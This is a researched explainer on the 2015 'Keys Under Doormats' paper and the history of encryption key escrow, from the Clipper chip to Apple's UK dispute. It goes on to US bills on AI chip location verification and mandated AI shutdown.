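# The 2015 "Keys Under Doormats" paper and privileged access to AI systems

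## The Clipper chip, wiretap systems and the origins of the paper

*Keys under doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, argues that governments cannot have guaranteed access to everyone's messages and devices without a serious risk that criminals and foreign spies will get in the same way. Its fifteen authors, who are computer scientists and security experts, released it as a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report in July 2015, and the *Journal of Cybersecurity* published it that November. They use the term "exceptional access" for what governments were asking for, a built-in way to reach data that the system would otherwise keep from them. They wrote about phones and messaging services, but people now point to the same history in disputes about AI because governments have begun to consider built-in powers over AI chips and models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips,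 has cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption device with a government key, as a warning against such powers.

A government may want to read what users type into an AI system and what the system answers. It may want to use the system without the limits its maker has set, as a military customer might, or to be able to stop the system. Only the wish to read closely resembles what police wanted from encrypted telephones. An AI model is made up of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. A company can watch and interrupt inference on its own computers, but not inference that someone else runs on a copy of the weights they have taken.

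### Encryption and key escrow

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a long number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the message. It is fast, but the two parties must first find a safe way to share the key. Public-key encryption, which the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976, lets two people who have never met write to each other in secret without first sharing a secret key. Each person has a pair of linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key, which the owner keeps secret, can decrypt it.

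Most systems combine the two methods. The sender's device generates a new symmetric key, called a session key, and encrypts the message with it. It then encrypts the session key with the recipient's public key and sends the encrypted message and the encrypted key together. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the service provider cannot read the message or produce a readable copy in response to a court order.

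One way around this is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key and hands it over on lawful demand. In a design that Abelson and colleagues describe as a common suggestion, the sender's device encrypts the session key a second time, with an escrow agent's public key. Police who intercept the message take this extra copy to the agent, who decrypts it for them. The mathematics is no harder than in ordinary encrypted email, but the agent's private key can open every message sent under the scheme and must be guarded for years. Critics call such an arrangement a backdoor, meaning a way into a system that bypasses its normal protection, though many proponents reject the word.

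### The conflict over encryption

Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments and their armies. Diffie and Hellman's work made it available to companies and private people, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, saw this as a threat from the start. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, describes export law as the government's main means of control. The law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and in 1994 the government refused most applications for software with keys longer than 40 bits. (Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try; 40 bits allow about a trillion.) Some firms made a strong product for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, while others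 could not afford two versions and sold the weak one at home as well. When the engineer Phil Karn asked in 1994 whether he could send a cryptography textbook abroad, the State Department allowed the book but classed a floppy disk with the same source code as a defence article.

In 1992 the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of court-ordered wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) cites the official wiretap count for 2010, when police met encryption six times in 3,194 cases and it never kept them from the evidence. Blaze attributes this to the fact that the readable text, or the key to it, nearly always sits on an ordinary computer that investigators can reach by other means. The figures show that the 1992 forecast was wrong, but they are weaker evidence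 about 2015 because they predate default encryption on popular phones and messaging services.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip for encrypting telephone calls. AT&T had announced a device that scrambled calls, and the government, afraid that criminals would buy it, persuaded the company to replace its cipher with the one on the new chip. That cipher, Skipjack, was a secret NSA design with 80-bit keys, while the civilian standard at the time used 56-bit keys. Buyers would get stronger encryption and manufacturers could export it freely, but the government would hold a key to every chip.

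Each chip had a serial number and its own "unit key". The government planned to split its copy of the unit key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department, so that neither could listen in alone. At the start of a conversation, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from the other data and used to detect changes to them. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all the chips. Agents with a warrant would record the call, decrypt the block with the family key, read the serial number, obtain the two halves of the unit key and use them to recover the session key. To make users send the block, the designers made the receiving chip decrypt the conversation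 only after it received a valid block.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested that last safeguard on a prototype card that the NSA had given him. He reasoned in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) that the receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it can verify the checksum but not whether the 80 bits in the middle hold the real session key. Because the checksum is only 16 bits long, a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could run a program that fed random strings to the user's own card until one passed, which would take 65,536 trials on average. At 38 milliseconds a trial, this took about 42 minutes, and sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept the forged block and decrypt the message, but police who opened the block would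 find random bits instead of the session key. The delay ruled this method out for most telephone calls but hardly mattered for e-mail or stored files. If both users wanted to avoid the government, it was easier for the sender to leave the block out and for the recipient's chip to generate and accept its own.

The Clipper flaw let users evade a control they were subject to, but recent commentary on AI sometimes wrongly describes it as having let outsiders read people's messages. Blaze states that none of his methods lets an attacker discover the contents of encrypted traffic, and adds that in a sense they made users safer, because they removed the access field as a point of attack. NIST relied on an earlier version of the same passage in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* of June 1994, and said that government researchers had known a determined user could nullify the access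 feature. The fear that thieves or spies would get hold of the escrowed keys was a serious but separate objection. Clipper was never used widely enough to test it, since AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the system.

Repairs were possible but awkward. A 64-bit checksum would have made the search impractical, but it did not fit in the 128-bit block, and a larger block would have required re-engineering the chips and the products that used them. If a chip had locked itself after too many bad blocks, anyone could have disabled it by sending noise down the line.

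Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper, but Blaze, looking back in 2011, thought the plan would have failed even with a sounder mechanism. The growing database of keys was such an attractive target, and Clipper required expensive hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. The plan was also unpopular before his paper appeared. Of 320 comments that NIST received in 1993, two were favourable. The government's response fits his view too, since it dropped the chip instead of lengthening the checksum, then spent several more years trying to get companies to adopt escrow in software.

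### The 1997 report

The software proposals differed in who would hold the keys and how. In 1997, eleven specialists, all of whom later signed the 2015 paper, published a report that deliberately ignored those differences. In the edition they reissued a year later, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), they asked what any scheme would need to meet the government's specifications. Access had to be secret from the user and cover practically all encryption, including live communications. It also had to be fast, and US rules gave an escrow agent two hours to answer a request, at any time of day or night.

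They attribute most of the trouble to these demands. A company that keeps a spare key to its own archive can put it in a bank safe and ask a supervisor who knows the staff to decide who may use it. An agent serving the police can do neither. It must keep an extremely sensitive key within constant reach, where a bribed employee can misuse it and an intruder can look for it. Within two hours, it must check that a request comes from one of the more than 17,000 police forces in the United States and that the court order is genuine and names the right person. The user, who has the most reason to notice abuse, never learns of the request. Escrow also destroys forward secrecy, the practice of using a fresh key for each session and deleting it afterwards so that a later theft of keys does not expose old messages, because any key the police may want later must be kept.

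The authors concluded that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same systems without escrow, and that building them at the required size was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". They did not claim it was impossible, and they granted that small key-recovery systems work and that many organisations run them. They also declined to weigh the benefit to the police, and left it to the advocates of escrow to show that it exceeded the drawbacks. Their argument in 1997 was weakest in its evidence. Apart from the flaws in Clipper and some other early designs, they relied on professional judgement about a system that nobody had built.

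The policy collapsed anyway. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all controls on exports of retail encryption, and the new rules took effect the following January. Abelson and colleagues attribute the end of escrow to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some US allies; *A Milestone in Encryption Control* singles out the industry's argument that escrow would stunt the growth of American technology companies. In March 2015 researchers found that many phones and websites still supported the old, weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a connection to use them, break the key within hours and steal passwords. This is a much better example than Clipper of how government encryption policy in the 1990s exposed users to outsiders.

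### Wiretap systems in service

The evidence that the 1997 report lacked came from telephone networks. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires US telephone carriers to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps. Kehl and colleagues recount that privacy groups won an important exception, under which a carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless it has the key. Other countries made similar demands, and manufacturers began to build lawful intercept systems, equipment that lets the operator of a telephone or internet network carry out such wiretaps. These systems store no escrowed keys, but they share the central feature of escrow, a built-in entrance for an authorised listener.

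The best-documented abuse took place in Greece. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it from parliamentary testimony. Vodafone Greece used Ericsson switches, the computers that connect calls. A software upgrade in early 2003 let the switches copy a tapped call to a second line, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program that staff use to enter warrants and that records every tap. In August 2004 intruders installed patches in 29 blocks of the switches' code. The patches turned on the copying function directly, hid the list of tapped numbers in a private area of memory and altered the commands that would have shown the extra processes running. Copies of the calls went to prepaid "shadow" phones. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.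 The operation was discovered only because some text messages failed to arrive in January 2005 and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why.

Abelson and colleagues say that the tapping lasted ten months and that its victims were 100 senior members of the government. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis, the software was in place for about seven months before its removal on 8 March 2005, and the victims included journalists and peace activists. Vodafone deleted the rogue code at once, which probably warned the culprits, and Prevelakis and Spinellis could not name them in 2007. The Intercept (2015) later investigated whether a rogue NSA operation was responsible.

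According to Spinellis, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Blaze took the case as evidence that wiretap interfaces become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on the poor logging. Both men later co-wrote the 2015 paper. Both points hold. The intruders used a wiretapping system that was already there and did not have to write their own. An operator that compared active taps with warrants would have had a fair chance of catching them, but Vodafone lacked the software to do this.

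In Italy, investigators in 2006 uncovered a spying operation around Telecom Italia, the national carrier, that had affected about 6,000 people. Private companies and reporters linked to the military intelligence service SISMI obtained information through the system for legal wiretaps, according to *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal*, a report by the digital-rights network EDRi. Adamo Bove, a surveillance expert who managed the system for the company's mobile arm, had found a flaw that let people enter without leaving a trace, and had told the magistrates. Police arrested twenty people in one week, including the carrier's former head of security, according to The Independent. Better defences against hackers would have done little here, because the main threat was the kind of corrupt insider described in the 1997 paper.

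These two companies may have been badly run, or the equipment itself may be hard to secure. "Keys Under Doormats" reports that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with government wiretap rules, it found security problems in every switch submitted for testing. Abelson and colleagues mention this in a single sentence, without saying how many switches were tested or describing the faults, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the finding. They add that in 2010 an IBM researcher found a Cisco design for intercepting internet traffic to be insecure, after several European carriers had already put versions of it into use.

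The largest case came to light in autumn 2024, nine years after the paper. Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telecommunications companies. That November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October that the intruders might have had access for months to the infrastructure that carriers use to answer such requests. The joint statement does not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems that the 1994 law requires, as many commentators said. They may have entered by another route and found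 the wiretap data once they were inside. The route matters less to the argument against exceptional access than it may seem, because a list of the people a government is watching is worth stealing however the thief gets in. Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, as "Keys Under Doormats" noted.

### What Comey and Cameron asked for

By 2014 the dispute over encryption had moved to smartphones. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in 2013, technology companies encrypted more of the data they handled, and in September 2014 Apple and then Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. In October the FBI's director, James Comey, said the companies were letting people place themselves beyond the law, and called on Congress to act. "We aren't seeking a back-door approach," he said. "We want to use the front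 door". He meant access under court orders, through interception features that companies would design into their products from the start rather than improvise when police asked for access. Comey acknowledged that adversaries exploit any vulnerability they find, and offered early design as the remedy.

In January 2015, after the murders at the Paris magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the British prime minister, David Cameron, said the country should not allow any means of communication that the state could not read in extreme cases, even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary. Taken literally, his position ruled out end-to-end encryption for everyone in Britain.

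Neither man said how it should work. The Clipper proposal had come with a chip that Blaze could put in a card reader and test, but in 2015 there was no design to examine. Abelson and colleagues complained that Comey's remarks were the closest thing to a specification they could find, so they had to work out for themselves what a system that met these demands would look like.

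## What the 2015 paper argued, and the replies to it

Police in many countries already have surveillance powers, and Abelson and colleagues asked what engineers would have to build to extend those powers to encrypted services. They found that this exceptional access would reverse security practices that companies were just adopting, make systems more complex, and create concentrated targets for attackers. They thought the conflict between national jurisdictions might be the greatest problem.

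Complexity is dangerous because every new feature can interact with others in ways that nobody planned. Wiretapping rules covered telephone and internet carriers with similar equipment, whereas a rule for all encrypted services would require hundreds of thousands of developers to build and test new features. Police would use those features in secret, which makes faults harder to find. "Keys Under Doormats" illustrates the danger with OpenSSL, the software that about two-thirds of websites used to encrypt their traffic. Its Heartbleed bug, a single missing check, was in the code for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft. No government had asked for the faulty code, so the case shows only how hard ordinary encryption is to get right. It is reasonable to infer from it that access features would make matters worse.

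"Keys Under Doormats" argues that whoever keeps the keys that unlock everyone's data becomes a concentrated target. Engineers would normally store such keys offline or split them among several holders, but the paper argues that police want data too quickly for either to be practical. It cites the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security had just exposed sensitive data from many federal agencies. This part of the argument depends on the demand for speed, and some later proposals try to avoid the problem by making access slow.

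### The messaging scenario

In the common escrow design, a message from Alice to Bob travels with two encrypted copies of its session key, one for Bob and one for the escrow agent. Companies were already moving away from sending session keys with messages, even without escrow, because anyone who steals Bob's private key can open every message that relied on it. With forward secrecy, the two devices negotiate a new key for each session and use their long-term keys only to prove who they are. An intruder can then read only messages sent between the break-in and its discovery, and must interfere with each exchange as it happens. Under escrow, the agent's copy of the session key stays with the message even if Alice and Bob delete theirs, and the agent's private key can still open it years later. Abelson and colleagues conclude that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with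 forward secrecy.

In an invented example, a service has one million users who each send 50 messages a day, for a daily total of 50 million. A thief who steals the escrow key after a year can read that year's 18.25 billion messages. If the service uses forward secrecy instead, and an intruder spends ten days inside it before anyone notices, the intruder can read at most 500 million. The larger figure assumes that the thief also has copies of the encrypted messages, which a foreign intelligence service that taps cables might have but an ordinary criminal probably would not. It also assumes a single escrow key for the whole year. Changing the key every month would cut the number of messages exposed by one theft to about 1.5 billion, but only if the escrow agent destroyed the old keys or put them where the thief could not reach them. Police who want to search a year of past messages need the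 old keys to stay available, which leaves all of those messages at risk.

Modern services also use authenticated encryption, in which one key both keeps a message secret and proves that nobody has forged or altered it. The sender's device uses the key to compute a short tag from the message, and the recipient's device accepts the message only if the tag matches. Anyone who has the key can compute a valid tag for any text. If police receive the key during a conversation, as they must for live interception, they or someone who steals it from them can send one person messages that appear to come from the other. Engineers could return to separate keys for secrecy and authentication, and escrow only the secrecy key. "Keys Under Doormats" argues that this would double the computing work and give programmers more chances to make mistakes. Separate keys would prevent the forgery, but keeping the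 secrecy key would still mean losing forward secrecy.

In a shorter version of the paper published in October 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote, "The greatest impediment to exceptional access may be jurisdiction." Someone must hold the escrow key. Within the United States it could be the FBI, under the control of the courts. But German and French companies might refuse to use a system that let the US government read their data, especially if they could buy a local one that did not. If Alice is in the United States and Bob is in China, both governments may want a copy of the session key, or each may insist on a veto over the other's requests. Software could use location to choose the right government, but users can fake their location. Criminals could also buy their software in a country that does not take part, and to stop them a government would have to block foreign apps at the border.

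### The locked phone

The second scenario concerns a phone that police have seized with a warrant. A phone encrypts its storage with a random key, and protects that key with a second key derived from the user's passcode and often from a number unique to the device. To guarantee access, the maker would have to store an extra copy of the storage key, encrypted so that the maker or the police could decrypt it.

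Many companies already do this with their employees' laptops, and the authors accept that it works tolerably well within one company or a well-regulated industry. A phone maker would have to do it for the whole world. It would need to recognise genuine requests from thousands of police forces and check that each agency lawfully possessed the phone. If each country's police installed their own key in phones sold there, they would have no key to the phones of foreign visitors, who are often of interest in terrorism cases. Installing keys at the border would give border guards everywhere a chance to put spyware on travellers' phones.

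### Airliners and the burden of proof

Abelson and colleagues compare exceptional access to a rule that people on the ground must be able to take control of any airliner. This power would be useful against a hijacker or a suicidal pilot, but it would require a complex and expensive system across many countries, and the risks would be massive. They say that people occasionally propose it and nobody takes it seriously. The comparison clearly separates what is desirable from what is feasible, but it does not measure the risk in either case, and it persuades only readers who already oppose remote control of airliners. Because it concerns control of a machine, it fits proposals to stop machines remotely at least as well as proposals to read messages.

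The authors then list about two dozen points that a government should settle before it drafts a law, under four headings:

- **Scope, limitations and freedoms:** which systems the law would cover, whether users could add their own encryption on top, and how the design would prevent covert mass surveillance.
- **Planning and design:** what the scheme would cost, who would take part in designing it, and whether outsiders could review the details. The authors recall that a well-known protocol from 1978 contained a flaw that nobody found until 1995.
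- **Deployment and operation:** who would certify apps, and who would be liable when, "not if", critical keys leaked.
- **Evaluation, assessment and evolution:** how anyone would measure benefits and abuse, and what would cause the programme to end.

"Keys Under Doormats" bases its conclusion on engineering judgement and does not claim to prove that secure exceptional access is impossible. It argues that the known ways of guaranteeing access carry serious risks, that experience with similar systems is bad, and that nobody has specified a better design. It concludes that anyone who wants access must produce a concrete proposal that others can examine, and that legislators should reject the idea until then. Some of its language is stronger, such as when it calls the proposals "unworkable in practice". Supporters of access can fairly object that this standard is hard to meet, since a flaw may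 stay hidden for seventeen years and no review could rule it out, but the alternative is to put an unexamined system into everybody's phone.

Others have drawn a simpler argument from the same material. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, describe it as a tautology, in which a system that lets someone else in is insecure because someone else can get in. This argument is weaker than the 2015 paper's because it applies equally to a company that can send software updates to its users' phones, and it doesn't show how large the added risk is.

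### Comey's front door and Ozzie's vault

Neither designing access in early, as Comey proposed, nor requiring a warrant changes what a thief can do with a stolen key. Early design is better than improvisation, and warrants restrain honest police, but the Greek wiretappers used a function that the manufacturer had designed in advance for lawful use.

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect of Microsoft, proposed a more specific scheme, called Clear, in 2018. Each phone encrypts its own passcode with the maker's public key. Police who have a warrant and the phone make it display the encrypted passcode, which they send to the maker. Trusted employees decrypt it with a private key that never leaves the maker's vault. Each passcode opens only one phone, and unlocking permanently disables that phone, so that nobody can alter its contents and the owner can see that something has happened. According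 to a *Wired* article that pbokelly (2018) quoted, Ozzie argued that his system would add no new kind of weakness because phone makers already guard equally important keys, the ones that certify software updates.

In a 2018 op-ed in Ars Technica, five specialists replied that a maker would use an access key far more often than an update key, which makes the access key harder to protect. The maker would also have to check requests from about 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone. The cryptographer Eran Tromer had meanwhile found a way for an attacker to get a victim's passcode through the police, without their knowing. The attacker, who has the victim's phone, makes it display its encrypted passcode and modifies a second phone of the same model to show the same code. The attacker then gives the police a reason to seize and unlock the second phone. The maker sends the police the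 victim's passcode, and when they enter it, the modified phone sends it to the attacker.

Ozzie had shown the design to a small group that included experienced cryptographers, and none of them noticed the problem. The attack exploits the difficulty of tying a request to the device that police actually hold, which the 2015 paper had raised about phones. The episode is good evidence that such flaws are easy to miss, but much weaker evidence of mass danger, because the attacker needs the victim's phone and has to deceive the police each time. Ozzie's scheme also avoids the worst result of the messaging scenario, in which one stolen key opens a year of intercepted messages, because a thief with the maker's key would still need each phone.

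### Weighing costs against benefits

Two expert reports moved the discussion away from whether access could ever be safe. In 2018, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published questions for judging any proposal by its usefulness to investigators and its effects on security, privacy and commerce. In 2019, a working group of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, suggested that people stop arguing about encryption in general and focus on data stored on seized phones. The group thought a constructive discussion was more likely there than over messages in transit. Neither report endorsed a particular design.

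This was a fair correction, because the 2015 paper barely discusses the crimes that police fail to solve for lack of access. But supporters of access soon credited the National Academies report with more than it contained. Schneier (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, complains that people were citing the report as evidence that engineers were developing secure backdoors. The lawyer Alan Rozenshtein, for example, wrote that it undermined the view that secure access was too implausible to be worth attempting. Schneier, who had signed the 2015 paper, answers that designing a backdoor is easy but building the system around it is hard. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because weighing the benefits of access against its drawbacks also requires a complete system to examine.

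### The silent participant

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made the most serious official reply. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they agree that a global escrow key in government hands would be "catastrophically dumb". Three of their six principles are that police cannot expect access in every case, that a scheme should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users, and that transparency is essential. Chloe Squires, the Home Office's national security director, said in written testimony that the department had adopted the principles as the basis for its dealings with industry.

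A messaging company normally tells each user's device which public keys belong to the people in a chat. Under Levy and Robinson's proposal, a company that received a warrant would add a police key to that list. The sender's device would then encrypt each message for the police as it does for any other member, and the app would hide the notice that someone had joined. Levy and Robinson compare this to clipping a wire onto a telephone line and say that it does not change the encryption.

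The method avoids the forward-secrecy objection, because nobody stores old session keys and police receive only messages sent after they join. The app must still mislead its user, however. Landau (2018), another signatory of the 2015 paper, praises the principles in *Exceptional Access* but concludes that the proposal does not meet them. Landau recalls that the *Guardian* had wrongly reported a backdoor in WhatsApp, which worried journalists and human rights workers. Specialists could reassure them because WhatsApp had published how its system worked. If companies hid participants, specialists could no longer do so.

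*Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019), which 47 organisations, companies and experts signed, describes the "safety numbers" that Signal users can compare, for instance over the telephone, to confirm that nobody has substituted a key. The app would have to defeat such checks as well as hide the new member. Levy and Robinson had already answered part of this by saying that the company would suppress notices only for the target and perhaps the target's contacts. But the code that can hide a participant would be in everybody's app, where a mistake could affect every user and other governments could demand to use it. The signatories also doubt that internal rules would prevent misuse, and cite an American case in which 104 officers looked up one former colleague's driving licence record 425 times.

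### Spreading trust

If the danger lies in one key with one holder, involving more people is a natural remedy. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler propose that courts, watchdogs and universities jointly approve each request to open a phone. Police would then have to find a randomly chosen set of other phone owners and get a digital signature from each of their devices. This would make it very hard for a thief to open a phone in secret or for a government to open millions of them. The scheme covers only phones and needs secure hardware and at least some independent institutions. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler do not expect police to prefer it, because it gives up the speed that police have asked for.

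Other designs limit access by making it expensive. In a 2018 scheme by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia, opening each message would require a computation costing between $1,000 and $1 million, which a rich foreign government could afford. *Seldom* (2024), which surveys such methods, objects that this slows access without reserving it for the police, and does nothing to make its use visible.

He, Shan and colleagues, who built a Chinese identity system for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), respond directly to the 2015 paper in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). In their system, the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to which pseudonym, so an authority must compel both agencies to trace an agent to its owner. They argue that this removes the concentrated target and partly answers the 2015 paper's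 point about complexity. They concede that it does not answer the worry that building such a power makes it normal, and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. Someone who broke into one agency would get only half of what is needed to identify an owner. However, the system reveals identities and does not decrypt messages, so it does not address the problem of forward secrecy.

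### Britain's demand to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data, including backups and photos, on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys to backups and photos and can decrypt them when it receives a lawful order.

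Apple responded by withdrawing the setting in Britain. New users there could no longer turn it on, and existing users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple said that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would, and that 15 kinds of iCloud data would remain end-to-end encrypted by default. Withdrawing the setting let Apple avoid building a new means of access for the government, but British users lost a protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's key storage. Without it, they have the same security as the many customers elsewhere who never turned the setting on. Abelson and colleagues had asked how many companies would leave a market that required exceptional access, and in this case Apple stayed in the market but removed the feature.

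Apple's dispute with the Home Office also bears out the 2015 paper's warning about jurisdiction. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* cites an August 2025 court filing stating that the government's notice would give Apple the ability to access the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. Donald Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China, and his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered a legal review. The government reportedly withdrew that notice and issued another, believed to cover only Britain, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Because the text of both notices is still secret, outside experts cannot give the British requirement the technical examination that "Keys Under Doormats" called for, or check it against GCHQ's own principle of transparency.

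Apple and campaign groups including Privacy International and Liberty have challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. For almost two years ministers refused to confirm that any notice existed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal's judges rejected that position on 19 November 2026 and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They found that confirming the notice would tell adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. Schneier (2026) wrote in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that "we all kind of knew" about the notice.

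The government says Apple has helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers at all, and whether the interference with privacy goes further than its aim requires. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. In late November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, which Apple offered everywhere else.

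## Location checks in AI chips and mandated shutdown of AI models

Critics have compared two bills before the US Congress to the Clipper chip, although neither would let the government read anyone's messages. The Chip Security Act would have companies verify where exported AI chips end up, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have the operators of the largest AI models keep the means to shut them down. Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it) and availability (keeping a system running when its users need it). Escrowed keys endanger confidentiality and a remote off switch endangers availability, so an argument against escrowed keys does not automatically apply to an off switch.

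### What the Chip Security Act requires

The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but smugglers still bring in these and other restricted chips. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, estimates in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill of that name, that about 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled into China in 2024. FDD Action (2026), which also supports the bill, cites a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025.

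Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) as H.R. 3447 in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version (S. 1705). The original House text required location verification in every exported AI chip within 180 days. In June 2026, Huizenga filed a looser version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which gives the Commerce Department a year and starts with a feasibility study. Exported chips would then need a mechanism that reliably shows whether they have gone to a country under a US arms embargo or to another destination the department names. The department could accept periodic inspections, periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, or an electronic check. The rules would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States.

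Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections give an owner time to move incriminating equipment, which is why nuclear inspectors also come without warning.

The electronic check relies on the speed of light. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds over fibre means the chip is at most 80 kilometres, or 50 miles, away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. To pass off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the Singapore server. The CAIS Action Fund says the method is accurate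 to about 50 miles, needs only a software update, and already has prototypes running on Nvidia's H100 chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's own engineers may disagree. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It is much less certain that a location check would withstand a smuggler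 with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include it. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, with the final text due in December. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to pass the defence bill without harming the AI chip industry. The Chip Security Act had not become law by the start of December.

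### Nvidia, Beijing and the kill-switch clause

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and remarks by American AI experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It did not publish a test of the chip.

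Nvidia responded within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips contained none of these things and never should. Reber argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Reber presents Clipper as the main warning and says its flaws let malicious parties tamper with software, but the flaw that Blaze found let users escape the wiretap.

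Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to write this. It wanted to reassure Chinese buyers and discourage Congress from adding requirements to its exports, and it earns money on a chip wherever the chip ends up. The point about a single failure is still good, but it concerns switches that can disable a chip. Reber does not discuss location checks, and he explicitly approves of software features that the user controls.

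The CAIS Action Fund uses that last remark against Nvidia. It also replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which is an overstatement. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause removes any duty to impose a kill switch without forbidding one. The secretary could still require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later study, and the next few lines preserve the government's other powers over exports. Courts would probably be sceptical of a secretary who used this bill to demand a kill switch, but a ban would give stronger protection.

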